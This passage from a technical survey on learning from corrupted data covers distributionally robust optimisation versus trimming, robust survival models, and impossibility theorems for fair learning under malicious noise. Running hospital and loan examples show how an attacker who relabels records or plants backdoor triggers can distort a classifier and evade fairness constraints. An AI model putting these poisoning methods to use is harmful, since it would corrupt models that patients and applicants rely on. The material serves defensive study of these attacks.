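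A corollary translates spurious correlation into imbalance. The strength α of the correlation is the share of positive examples that have the attribute minus the share of negative examples that have it. The imbalance ratio r is the number of positive examples with the attribute for each negative example with it. Mehta calls the two equivalent when

r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α) × P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0)

At the first hospital, α is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the formula gives 19 × 0.25 = 4.75. Counting patients gives the same ratio, since 19% are sick with a mark and 4% are healthy with one. The two match exactly because both are calculated from the same proportions. If a share q of positives and 1 − q of negatives have the attribute, then α = 2q − 1, and (1 + α)/(1 − α) is q/(1 − q). In this symmetric case, the corollary only restates a dataset's proportions and doesn't predict accuracy or anything about a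 second dataset. Without the symmetry, the formula can give the wrong ratio. If half of the sick and a tenth of the healthy had a mark, in classes of equal size, the formula would give 2.3, but the true ratio would be 5.

Mehta reports that the theory predicted the difference in worst-group accuracy to within one point for six pairs of datasets. The paper's other results do not fit this well:

- For CelebA and a census dataset, the reported difference is 3.7 points. Under ERM, the paper's own accuracies for the two are 47.2% and 71.2%.
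- For CelebA and a set of online comments, the reported difference is 5.1 points. The listed accuracies differ by at least 10 points under all four training methods.
- One pair matches coloured digits with α = 0.95 to a 10:1 imbalance. The corollary gives 39:1.

The transfer experiments are even harder to understand. Mehta trained a model on one task, applied it to another, and reports accuracy within 2.6 points of a model trained on the second task. The paper states that this needs only forward passes, so the trained network runs on the new data without further training. But one of the transfers goes from photographs of faces to census records, and a network that predicts hair colour from pixels cannot take a person's occupation as input. Another goes from birds to coloured digits, where there is no reason for the output "waterbird" to correspond to one class of digits rather than the other.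 The theorem itself requires both problems to have the same inputs. Reusing a training method or its settings on a new task would be plausible, but it would require training again.

### A trigger as an attribute that nobody recorded

Mehta's framework leaves out poisoning, but a backdoor trigger looks like a natural candidate for the attribute A. Liu and colleagues treat the trigger as a planted spurious feature. A model with a working backdoor violates separation as plainly as the mark rule does, because the trigger changes its prediction regardless of the true label.

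The violation does not show up in the poisoned data, even if someone has recorded which images carry the trigger. Every triggered image has the attacker's label, so images with and without the trigger can be compared only within that label, where the model makes the same prediction for both. A network that fits its training data perfectly therefore has B = 0, even though its backdoor works every time.

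Makar and D'Amour rule this situation out by assuming that the training data contain every combination of label and attribute that can appear at deployment. They note that a model's behaviour on unseen combinations cannot be learned from the data, and computing their weights here would require dividing by zero. Inferring the environments does not help either, since no division of the data can produce an environment in which the trigger appears with a different label. The missing combination has to come from outside the data, for example from someone who finds some triggered images and corrects their labels. Correcting labels does not help against attackers who add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, because those labels are already correct.

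Separation compares patients with the same label, so it can mislead when someone has changed the labels, as the hospital's contributor did. After the attack, the records list 900 minority patients as healthy, but 100 of them are sick. The even tissue rule flags about 90 of those 100 and 50 of the other 800. That is 16% of the 900, compared with 6% of the majority patients recorded as healthy. Enforcing equalised odds on these records would therefore penalise a rule that treats both groups alike.

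Demographic parity does not use the labels, so the attack cannot affect it. The even tissue rule flags 23% of each group before and after the attack, while the split mark rule that ERM selects keeps its large gap between groups. This case matches the first row of Anthis and Veitch's table, with an attacker in place of the police. A developer who recognised this could reject the split mark rule without finding a single altered record. The mark rule would still pass, because it has no gap either. The test also relies on the disease being equally common in both groups, but in the altered records its rate is 20% in the majority and 10% in the minority.

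## Whether high-loss examples should count for more or be discarded

DRO gives more weight to the examples that a model predicts worst, because they may come from a group that the model fits poorly. Robust statisticians often do the opposite and trim these examples, because they may be errors or may have been planted by an attacker.

### Two hundred records with the same loss

Suppose the hospital has partly trained a model on its 10,000 records, including those the contributor altered. The model has a loss of 1 on each of 200 minority records and 0.1 on each of the others. The contributor altered 100 of the 200. The other 100 are correct, and their loss is high because the model has learned too little about the minority.

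| Objective | Weight on the 100 altered records | Weight on the 100 correct high-loss records | Weight on the other 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Average of the worst 2% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Average after trimming the worst 2% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Averaging the loss over the worst 2% of records is the CVaR objective at α = 2%. It raises the weight of the contributor's altered records from 1% to 50% of the training objective. Trimming the worst 2% removes the altered records, but it also removes 100 correct records from the patients the model serves worst, a tenth of the minority's data.

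Both halves have the same losses, so a procedure that uses only the losses cannot identify which 100 records the contributor altered. Trimming exactly 1%, the true corruption rate, does not help, because 200 records tie for 100 places. Trimming would remove exactly the altered records if their loss were 1.01, and exactly the correct ones if it were 0.99.

An altered record may not have a high loss. After the contributor's attack, the mark rule misclassifies 150 minority records, including the 100 altered ones. But ERM then selects the split mark rule, which misclassifies 100 minority records, all correctly labelled "sick". Trimming those 100 records would leave no minority patients recorded as sick.

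Under the 0–1 loss, rules rank the same whether high-loss examples count for more or are discarded. Taking the worst case over a total variation ball adds the same amount to every rule's risk. Trimming a fraction ε of the records, all of them errors, changes an error rate R to (R − ε)/(1 − ε), which also keeps the rules in order. After trimming with ε = 1%, the split mark rule still has a lower error rate than the mark rule, 4.5% compared with 5.1%. The choice therefore matters for graded losses, and for learners that trim with one model before they train the next.

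### Whether the damage comes before or after the decision

Blanchet and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether errors arise before or after the decision. They describe each approach as a game between a statistician and nature. In DRO, the statistician moves first and nature then picks the worst test distribution, which is why the objective contains a maximum.

In robust statistics, nature contaminates the data first. The statistician sees the result, knows that nature has no moves left, and can try to undo the damage. Let ℛ be the set of distributions that the data might have had before contamination. A natural strategy is to choose the model together with the most favourable member of ℛ:

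minimise over θ: minimum over Q in ℛ of E_Q[loss(θ; X, Y)]

The maximum makes DRO pessimistic and raises the weight of high-loss examples. The second minimum makes robust statistics optimistic and lowers it.

Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the optimistic strategy with a result by Jiang and Xie. Suppose five scans have brightness 10, 11, 12, 13 and 1,000, the last because of a typing error. Their mean is 209.2. Let the statistician choose an estimate θ and a weight ωᵢ for each of the n scans, so as to

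minimise Σ ωᵢ(θ − xᵢ)², subject to Σ 1/ωᵢ = n²

For any given θ, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |θ − xᵢ|, so the faulty scan gets a very small weight. With these weights, the sum equals the square of the average distance, (Σ|θ − xᵢ|/n)². The median minimises this, so the estimate is 12.

Optimism can also achieve the smallest possible worst-case error, up to constant factors. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of estimating a mean from data that rarely take extreme values, with ℛ restricted to distributions whose mean barely changes when a small fraction of the data is removed.

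The order of events explains why the two fields want different guarantees, but it does not show which records are corrupted. With ε = 2%, the optimistic strategy treats all 200 high-loss records as false only because doing so gives the model its lowest loss. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that the optimistic formula does not itself provide a guarantee. Its supporters show that it reproduces well-known robust estimators, and infer from that resemblance that it offers protection.

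Chan and colleagues attribute the conflict to what each field assumes about the clean distribution. Researchers who use DRO usually assume nothing about it, so any planted outlier could be a genuine rare example. If 1% of the data may be corrupt, the possible clean distributions include one in which 1% of patients have the highest possible loss. If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite. Robust statisticians assume more, such as that clean data follow a bell curve, which rules out such distributions.

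They prove that a particular DRO ambiguity set, which allows for both corruption and sampling error, is the smallest set that contains the clean distribution with a required reliability. When they restrict this set to distributions of a known shape, such as the bell curve, with an unknown centre, the restricted set is never wider than the corresponding confidence interval from Huber's 1964 estimator. A pessimistic learner can therefore discount outliers too if the developer knows enough about clean data, but the hospital has no formula for the distribution of clean lung scans.

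### Trimming first, then reweighting

Hashimoto and colleagues used DRO to protect unlisted groups, but left open whether an algorithm could protect them and also resist outliers. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) propose an algorithm that discards the examples with the highest losses, then gives more weight to the high-loss examples that remain.

They first tested whether outliers explain DRO's poor results on COMPAS. On the original 5,049 training records, DRO was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM did only slightly worse, while DRO did much worse.

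Their method, DORO, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the loss of every example in a small batch and sort the losses.
2. Set aside the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Apply a DRO objective, either CVaR or the chi-squared version, to the rest.
4. Adjust the model slightly to lower that objective, then draw a new batch.

An example that DORO removes from one batch can return in a later one if its loss has fallen. In the hospital example, with ε = 1% and α = 2%, DORO removes 100 of the 200 high-loss records and averages the losses of the worst 198 records that remain in the dataset. If it breaks ties at random, the altered records get about 25% of the weight, compared with 50% under CVaR and 1% under ERM.

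The next table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-squared DRO | Chi-squared DRO with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

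Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in every comparison, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. The smallest gain, for chi-squared DRO on CelebA, is well within the margin of error. Trimming also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the course of training was 21.5 points under CVaR, 16.8 under CVaR with trimming, and 8.6 under ERM.

These results depend on group labels, even though the training does not. Zhai and colleagues chose the model and the values of α and ε by worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups in the validation data. They tried several ways to choose a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

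Their theory also protects small groups less than it first appears to. Let α be the share of the smallest group, and let σ² bound the average squared loss on clean data. They prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of two quantities:

3 × (the DORO objective on the contaminated data)  and  (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

But the average loss of a group with share α cannot exceed σ/√α, with or without DORO. The second quantity is below that limit only if ε/(1 − ε) is less than α/9, so the guarantee is uninformative once the corruption rate exceeds about a ninth of the smallest group's share. For the hospital's 10% minority, the threshold is 1.1%, just above the contributor's 1%. In Zhai and colleagues' version of CelebA, the smallest group has a share of about 0.8%, so the threshold is 0.09%. Yet DORO worked best there with ε at 0.5%, which they take to be near the real noise level.

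### Survival models

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend the idea to models that predict how long patients will live. The Cox model, the standard choice, compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time. One patient's effect on the loss therefore depends on the other patients, so there are no separate losses to sort.

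Their method gives each patient a weight and a cap on it. It raises the weights that would increase the loss most, up to their caps, then lowers the caps that contribute most to the loss, within limits set by ε, and then updates the model. When every example has its own loss, the same objective trims first and then reweights. CVaR with DORO's trimming is a special case.

Kim and colleagues simulated training data with 90% of patients from one group, 8% from another and 2% outliers. They measured accuracy by the C-index, which is the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, and guessing scores 0.5. The worst group's C-index was about 0.55 for the standard Cox model and nearly 0.70 for theirs.

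They also created outliers in two medical datasets, METABRIC (breast cancer) and FLC (a blood protein). For the linear models in the table, they took the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk and replaced their survival times with new ones based on the opposite risk. The Brier score measures the error in predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better.

| Dataset and measure | Standard Cox | Outlier-robust Cox | DRO alone | Trimming and reweighting |
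|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, worst-group C-index | 0.501 | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.613 |
| METABRIC, Brier score | 0.176 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| FLC, worst-group C-index | 0.618 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| FLC, Brier score | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.119 |

The combined method ranked patients in the worst group most accurately on both datasets, although its lead on FLC was small compared with the variation between runs. Its survival probabilities were the least accurate of the four methods. Kim and colleagues chose the settings using the loss among the worst-predicted validation patients, so even this step used no group labels. But the outliers they planted contradict the pattern in the data as strongly as possible, which makes them easier to trim than the hospital's relabelled scans.

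### When trimming keeps the outliers

Li and colleagues, in their work on contaminated data, propose two sanity checks for any method meant to handle both outliers and shift. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. DORO passes the second check, because it trims nothing when ε = 0. When α = 1, which corresponds to no shift, its algorithm simply minimises the average loss after trimming, which Li and colleagues show can fail badly.

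Their counterexample concerns estimating a mean, where the loss is the squared distance from the estimate. Suppose the data have 10,000 features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A clean point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so nearly every clean point lies about 100 units away. An attacker puts 1% of the data at a single point 100 units from the centre along one axis, so these outliers are no farther out than the clean points.

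The outliers still pull the average 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit towards them. Measured from that shifted average, the loss is 99² = 9,801 for each outlier and about 10,001 for a typical clean point. The highest 1% of losses all belong to clean points, so trimming discards those points and keeps every outlier. The next estimate is no better and may be worse. In general, the error is at least ε times the square root of the number of features.

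A filter from robust statistics detects this attack by its effect on the variance. Along the attacker's axis, the clean data have a variance of 1 and the contaminated data about 100. The filter finds the direction in which the data vary most, lowers the weight of the points farthest out in that direction, and repeats. If the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the remaining error in the mean is of order σ√ε, however many features there are.

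Li and colleagues build this filter into DRO for linear models. The norm penalty already prepares the model for a Wasserstein shift, so the remaining task is to minimise the average clean loss plus that penalty. Their algorithm gives each example a number βᵢ that tracks how steeply its loss changes with its score. For absolute error, the slope is +1 when the prediction is too high and −1 when it is too low. The algorithm then works in rounds:

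1. Estimate the clean average of βᵢxᵢ, using the filter.
2. Move the model's weights in the direction that this estimate indicates, allowing for the penalty.
3. Update each βᵢ from its own record, whether or not the record is corrupt.
4. After the last round, return an average of the weights from all rounds.

A corrupt record can distort its own βᵢ, but it can affect the model only through the filtered average. The loss must be Lipschitz so that every βᵢ is bounded and multiplying a clean input by βᵢ cannot turn it into an extreme outlier.

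The resulting model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable by at most Cσζ‖w*‖√ε, where C is a constant, w* is the best model, ζ is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the corruption rate. With σ = ζ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 5 and ε = 1%, the bound is 0.5C. Reducing the corruption rate to a quarter of that value would halve the bound.

The guarantee holds under strong contamination, whatever pattern the clean labels follow, but it covers only later shifts that change the inputs. The required sample size grows slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters.

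### The case for a single ambiguity set

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee proposed a different combination in 2023, outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO. Its ambiguity set is the one that Li and colleagues reject, a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ combined with a fraction ε of arbitrary records. They accept that it contains the test distribution, but object that it fails their check for data without a shift. At ρ = 0, the objective becomes

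(1 − ε) × (average loss of the worst 1 − ε of the data) + ε × (highest possible loss)

In the hospital example with ε = 1%, the worst case discards 100 of the records with a loss of 0.1 and adds 100 imaginary records with the highest possible loss. The altered records keep their full weight. For estimating a mean with squared error and a Wasserstein-1 ball, the worst-case loss is infinite for every estimate, whereas robust estimators have a finite error.

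A reasonable defence is that, at ε = 1%, averaging the worst 99% is almost the same as averaging everything, so the altered records' weight barely changes. The objective does not discount outliers, but it inflates their weight far less than CVaR at α = 2% does.

The practical version of the method also includes an assumption that weakens the criticism. It admits only distributions whose average squared distance from a reference point z₀ is at most s². At ρ = 0, its worst case is

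minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λs² + (average of the worst 1 − ε of loss(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖²)

The last term reduces the influence of distant records. With λ = 0.01, a record 100 units from z₀ has 100 subtracted from its loss. Li and colleagues obtain plain CVaR from this version only by letting s grow without limit, which removes the assumption. They regard the limit on distance as a computational aid, not part of the method's definition. But their own guarantee also depends on the clean data having bounded variance, so it seems fairer to compare the two methods with such assumptions in place.

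Even then, Li and colleagues have the better error bound for data with many features. They accept that the single set suits a different problem, in which outliers appear in the test distribution. For example, a bank that wants to survive rare market crashes should not trim them from its data.

Neither approach identifies the hospital's altered records. The contributor changed only labels, so those scans are no farther from z₀ than other scans. Li and colleagues' theorem would still limit the average damage to a linear model, but its guarantee does not cover the minority.

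### Which groups lose their records

Trimming by loss removes the largest share of records from whichever group the current model fits worst. Suppose the hospital cleans its unaltered records by discarding everything the majority tissue rule gets wrong. It loses 360 of 9,000 majority records (4%) and 300 of 1,000 minority records (30%), although all of the discarded records are correct. The minority's share of the data falls from 10% to 7.5%. The rule now fits every remaining record, so another round of training gives no reason to replace it. Cleaning with the even tissue rule would remove 7% of each group.

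Zhai and colleagues report error rates that suggest how large this effect could be in real data. On CelebA, ERM misclassified 5% of all test photographs but 46% of those in the worst-served group. On CivilComments the figures were 8% and 35%, while on COMPAS both were about 31%. Discarding every misclassified example would therefore remove about nine times as large a share of the worst-served group as of the whole dataset on CelebA, but about the same share of each on COMPAS. These are test errors, and networks often fit their training examples more closely, so trimming during training may have a smaller effect.

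Experiments varying ε, the fraction of examples DORO trims, provide some indirect evidence too. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as ε increased. At the best setting, 0.5%, the trimmed examples could include up to five-eighths of the smallest group, and at 1% they could include all of it. Average accuracy also fell when ε was too large, so the decline in worst-group accuracy does not prove that trimming removed mostly minority examples.

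The variance-based filter carries a similar risk. A small group with unusual scans increases the variance in some direction, just as a cluster of planted records does. If the group's share is no larger than ε, no method can determine from the training data alone whether the group is real, because the same data could have come from a clean distribution that includes the group or from an attacker adding those records to a distribution without it.

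A developer with group labels could trim the same percentage from each group. This would prevent trimming from falling mainly on the minority, but it would also help an attacker who targets the minority. In the example with 200 high-loss records, a 2% limit would remove only 20 minority records, so at least 80 of the 100 correct ones would stay, as would at least 80 of the altered ones.

### What extra information would settle a case

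The gradient of an example's loss contains more information than the loss, because it gives the direction in which the example would move the model. In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li and colleagues point out that an example with a high loss and a zero gradient cannot contribute to training. They weight each example by how well its gradient agrees with the combined gradient of the highest-loss examples, and give no weight to examples whose gradients oppose it. They also use the gradients to look for outliers.

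At the hospital, this could separate the 200 records into two sets without showing which is corrupt. Suppose the gradients from the altered records all point in one direction, and those from the correct records have the same total size but point at right angles to it. The combined gradient lies halfway between, so both sets align with it equally and get the same weight.

Knowing where the records came from could settle whether to give high-loss records more weight or discard them. If the hospital logged who entered each record, the altered ones would be listed under the same contributor, and a doctor could check a few before deciding whether to trust the rest. If the smallest group's share of the data is known to be many times larger than any plausible corruption rate, it is reasonable to trim a small fraction of the records and then reweight the rest, because trimming cannot remove most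 of the group.

The most direct solution is to check the high-loss records before trimming or reweighting them. Re-reading the 200 high-loss scans would find all 100 altered labels, whereas re-reading 200 scans chosen at random would find about two. The developer could then correct the altered labels and give the 100 neglected patients more weight.

Re-reading a model's errors finds altered records only while the model's predictions still differ from the attacker's labels. A doctor who re-read the split mark rule's errors would find no altered records, because that rule already fits those labels. Re-reading the scans on which two well-fitting rules disagree is safer. The mark rule and the split mark rule disagree on the 230 scans of minority patients with a mark, which include all 100 altered records.

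## Whether fair learning is possible from corrupted data

Konstantinov and Lampert prove that if a developer cannot re-check suspicious records, no learning algorithm can guarantee a fair model under malicious noise, however much data it has. Under this kind of noise, an adversary rewrites a random fraction ε of the records. The smaller a group is, the more unfairness the adversary can cause.

### The impossibility theorem

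Let s be the smaller group's share of the population. The theorem says that some sets of candidate rules defeat every learner. For any way of choosing a rule from such a set, there is a clean distribution and an adversary that make the learner choose badly with probability at least 1/2. Compared with another rule in the set, the chosen one has at least this much additional error and this much additional demographic parity gap:

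excess error = ε/(1 − ε)

excess parity gap = ε / (2s(1 − s)(1 − ε))

Once the second formula reaches 1, the largest possible gap, neither quantity grows any further. More data does not help. With 1% of records corrupted, the excess parity gap is:

| Smaller group's share | Excess parity gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 5.6 points |
| 2% | 25.8 points |
| 0.5% | 100 points |

A similar theorem covers equal opportunity, where the bound depends on the share of people who are in the smaller group and have a positive label. In a population with the hospital's proportions, sick minority patients make up 2%, and the excess equal opportunity gap is 25 points.

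### Two populations that produce the same records

The proof adapts the argument behind Kearns and Li's limit on accuracy, in which the adversary makes the data look the same whichever rule is correct.

Suppose a bank receives four kinds of loan application, and 10% of its applicants belong to a minority group. The bank does not know which of two possible populations its applicants come from.

| Application | First population | Second population | Records after corruption, in either case |
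|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.5%: majority, repay | The same | 88.6%: majority, repaid |
| B | 9.5%: minority, default | The same | 9.4%: minority, defaulted |
| C | 0.5%: minority, repay | 0.5%: majority, default | 0.5% of each |
| D | 0.5%: majority, default | 0.5%: minority, repay | 0.5% of each |

The bank has two candidate rules, and both approve A and reject B. The first also approves C and rejects D, which is always right in the first population. The second rejects C and approves D, which is always right in the second. Each rule errs on 1% of applicants in the other population.

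The adversary replaces the records it controls with C and D applications as they would appear in the other population. Each combination in the last two rows then makes up 0.5% of the records, whichever population is real. Since the bank sees the same data in both cases, it will choose the wrong rule at least half the time in one of them.

In the first population, the right rule approves 5.1% of the minority and 99.4% of the majority, a gap of 94.4 points. The wrong rule approves none of the minority and all of the majority, so the gap grows by 5.6 points. The theorem therefore limits how close a learner can get to the better rule, which may itself be very unfair.

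### Unfairness without any loss of accuracy

Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that an adversary can leave the learner with a rule that has the lowest possible error but an unnecessarily large parity gap. The excess gap is at least ε/(2s), which is 5 percentage points for a 10% minority at ε = 1%.

A change to the bank example shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone who submits application C or D repays, and the populations differ only in which of the two comes from the minority. Each rule wrongly rejects one kind, so both have an error of 0.5%. The fairer rule approves the minority's kind, but an adversary who adds records with false group membership can hide which kind that is. An accuracy check would not reveal the unfairness. Konstantinov and Lampert are especially concerned about systems that do not collect group membership when they make predictions, because bias in them could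 go unnoticed for a long time.

They also show that the adversary cannot do much worse than their theorems say, up to constant factors. Their learner minimises the error plus λ times the parity gap, both measured on the corrupted records. With enough data, this weighted sum on the clean distribution exceeds its lowest possible value by at most

3ε + λ × 4ε/(s/3 + ε)

When ε is small compared with s, the second term grows in proportion to ε/s, as the lower bound does. This establishes how the damage scales, but the constants are so large that the guarantee can be very weak. With ε = 1%, s = 10% and λ = 1, it allows an excess of 3 points for error and 92 points for the gap.

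The impossibility theorem also depends on the set of candidate rules. If the set included a rule that approves everyone, the bank could choose it and have no parity gap whatever the adversary did, though the error would be 10%. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every set, so Konstantinov and Lampert construct one that contains no such rule. This shows that no learner succeeds on all finite sets of rules, but not that a particular bank's model is vulnerable. When the data are clean and accuracy is the only goal, ERM does succeed on all finite sets.

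### Poisoning models trained to be fair

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked logistic regression models trained on two real datasets, COMPAS and Adult Income, with and without an equalised odds constraint. The attacker knew the clean training data and the constraint, and could choose records from a separate pool to add to the training data. The added records kept their true labels in the weaker attack, while in the stronger attack the attacker could also flip their labels.

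The next table gives the fairness gap on COMPAS test data. This gap is the larger of two differences in error rate between Black and white defendants, one for each true label. The attacker added one record for every ten clean ones, or 9% of the total.

| Constraint on the training data | No attack | Attack with true labels | Attack with label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
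| Gap of at most 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gap of at most 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| No gap | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The constraints reduced the gap as intended when there was no attack, but under attack, stricter constraints led to larger gaps, and every constrained model was at least as unfair as the unconstrained one. Accuracy also fell, and when the attacker added one record for every five clean ones, the constrained models did little better than always predicting the more common label.

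The added records mostly belonged to the smallest combination of group and label. The unconstrained model misclassified nearly all of them, but there were so few that this barely raised its overall error. They affected the fair model more because they changed the error rates it had to equalise. Its accuracy on white defendants, the majority, fell to match its apparent performance on Black defendants. The attack therefore hurt the majority more under a fair model and the minority more under an unconstrained one.

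The size of the effect may not carry over to the full dataset. Chang and colleagues removed the hardest-to-classify examples from the clean training and test data, because otherwise the models barely beat a constant prediction. They put those examples in the attacker's pool, so the attacker could add genuine records unlike any in the test data. However, adding hard examples at random did much less harm, with gaps between 0.09 and 0.19, so the attacker's choice of records clearly mattered.

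### When a fairness constraint repairs the data

By contrast, *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint can lead a learner to the most accurate classifier when ordinary empirical risk minimization would miss it.

Suppose an employer has 600 applicants from a disadvantaged group. The best available rule accepts 300 of them, of whom 200 are suitable, and rejects the other 300, of whom 100 are suitable. The employer's records omit two thirds of the group's suitable applicants, chosen at random. Even among those the rule would accept, unsuitable applicants now outnumber suitable ones by 100 to about 67, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) on these records rejects the whole group.

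An equal opportunity constraint prevents this. The best rule accepts 200 of the 300 suitable disadvantaged applicants in the full population and 67 of the 100 in the records. Its true positive rate is 67% in both, the same as in the advantaged group, so it still satisfies the constraint. A rule that rejects the whole disadvantaged group has a true positive rate of zero for that group, so the constraint would force it to reject every suitable applicant in the advantaged group too. This would add more errors than it removes unless the disadvantaged group makes up at least three quarters of the population.

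The general model has five parameters:

- **r** is the disadvantaged group's share of the population.
- **q** is the probability that a person's true label differs from the best rule's prediction.
- **k₊** and **k₋** are the fractions of the group's positive and negative examples that stay in the data.
- **v** is the fraction of the remaining positive examples that someone mislabels as negative.

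Blum and Stangl prove that ERM with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2q) + r[(1 − q)k₊(1 − 2v) − qk₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2q) + r[(1 − q)k₋ − qk₊(1 − 2v)] > 0

The first condition means that the best rule fits the biased data better than rejecting everyone does, and the second means that it fits better than accepting everyone does. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and q is below one third, both conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positives and some negatives remain.

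Other remedies work less often. Demographic parity fails even when the best rule makes no errors, because removing suitable applicants changes the share of the group that this rule accepts. Equalised odds can work with missing examples but not with mislabelled ones, which make the best rule appear to have more false positives in the disadvantaged group. Reweighting that group's positive examples so that their share matches the other group's can correct either problem alone. It can fail when both occur, because missing negatives can offset the mislabelled positives and leave the share of positives looking normal.

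These results require unlimited data and two groups that are equally predictable and have the same base rate. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the recovery result under equal opportunity to any data distribution and model class, provided that the most accurate classifier in the class is fair and meets a robustness condition.

The most important assumption is that the bias depends only on a person's group and label. The hospital's contributor violated it by relabelling only those sick minority patients with a mark. On the altered records, the mark rule has a true positive rate of 95% in the majority and 90% in the minority. If the constraint allowed a 5-point gap between the groups' rates, the learner would reject the split mark rule and recover the mark rule, which has the lowest error on the unaltered records. With no gap allowed, the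 learner would have to reject the mark rule too and would choose the even tissue rule. If the contributor had relabelled sick minority patients at random, the mark rule's true positive rate would have stayed near 95% in both groups.

This explains much of the disagreement with Chang and colleagues. A fairness constraint helps when the bias leaves the constrained quantity unchanged, but an attacker who knows the constraint will change that quantity.

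### Randomised decisions

Konstantinov and Lampert assume that the learner must return one of its candidate rules. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, let the learner change some decisions at random. Their classifier follows a candidate rule with probability 1 − p and otherwise decides by tossing a biased coin, and these probabilities can differ by group. They ask how much accuracy the learner loses on clean data if it has to satisfy the fairness constraint on the corrupted data.

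Suppose the minority is 10% of the population and a rule approves half of each group. An adversary then uses 1% of the data to add minority applicants whom the rule rejects, so the rule appears to approve only 45.4% of the minority. A learner limited to a fixed list of rules may have no similar rule that restores parity. A randomised learner can approve 8.4% of the rejected minority applicants at random, which brings the apparent rate back to 50% and changes the decision for only 0.42% of the population.

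The adversary can distort the approval rate of a small group more than that of a large one, but correcting a small group affects fewer people. The two effects cancel, so the total loss of accuracy is at most 2ε/(1 − ε), whatever the group sizes. Other criteria are harder to protect:

| Criterion | Largest loss of accuracy that an adversary can force |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to ε |
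| Calibration within groups | Proportional to ε |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √ε |
| Equalised odds | A constant, however small ε is |
| Equal precision in both groups | A constant, however small ε is |

For equal opportunity, suppose that half of a 10% minority has a positive label, and that a perfect rule exists. The adversary uses 1% of the data to add minority applicants who are identical to the real negatives but carry positive labels. These make up 17% of the minority's recorded positives, and the perfect rule rejects them all. To equalise the true positive rates, the learner can accept all the minority's negatives, which misclassifies 5% of the population, or reject 17% of the majority's positives, which misclassifies 7.6%. Mixing the two strategies is no better than using the first alone. Corrupting 1% of the data therefore lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, and randomising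 cannot help, because the learner cannot tell the added applicants from real negatives.

Under equalised odds, an adversary can make the classifier useless if the minority's share of the data is no larger than ε, the fraction the adversary can corrupt. It copies every minority record and gives the copy the opposite label. No rule can then distinguish positives from negatives in the minority, so a classifier that satisfies equalised odds can't distinguish them in the majority either. If the majority's labels are evenly split, half the predictions for that group will be wrong. Calibration avoids this because the learner can recalibrate each group separately, which keeps the damage inside the corrupted group. Multigroup robustness also aims to contain the damage in this way.

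These results are consistent with those of Konstantinov and Lampert, who measure the fairness gap on clean data. In the loan example, the original rule had no gap among real applicants. The correction restores parity on the corrupted records, but the rule now approves 54.2% of real minority applicants and 50% of real majority applicants.

Randomising can also reduce the gap on clean data, but only by a constant factor in the bank's two-population example. If the bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between its two rules, the excess gap is 2.8 points in either population instead of 5.6 in one of them. Randomising can also help when no data are corrupted. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which a randomised rule satisfies demographic parity with an error of 3/8, while the only deterministic rules that satisfy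 it treat everyone alike and have an error of 1/2.

By 2026, Blanc had shown that randomising can halve the lowest achievable error under malicious noise, answering a question open since 1999. The learner has to combine candidate rules by majority vote before randomising, because choosing at random among the original rules does not always achieve the lowest error. Blanc also found that under strong contamination, a trustworthy unlabelled sample reduces the lowest achievable error from 1.5ε to ε.

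Blanc's theorems do not directly limit fairness gaps. At ε = 1%, the lowest guaranteed error is about 0.5%, but all of those errors could fall on a 10% minority and shift its approval rate by 5 points. The possible gap still grows in proportion to ε/s. Using the same records better improves the constant, but a developer needs extra information or a weaker adversary to improve on that proportionality.

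### Several sources, most of them honest

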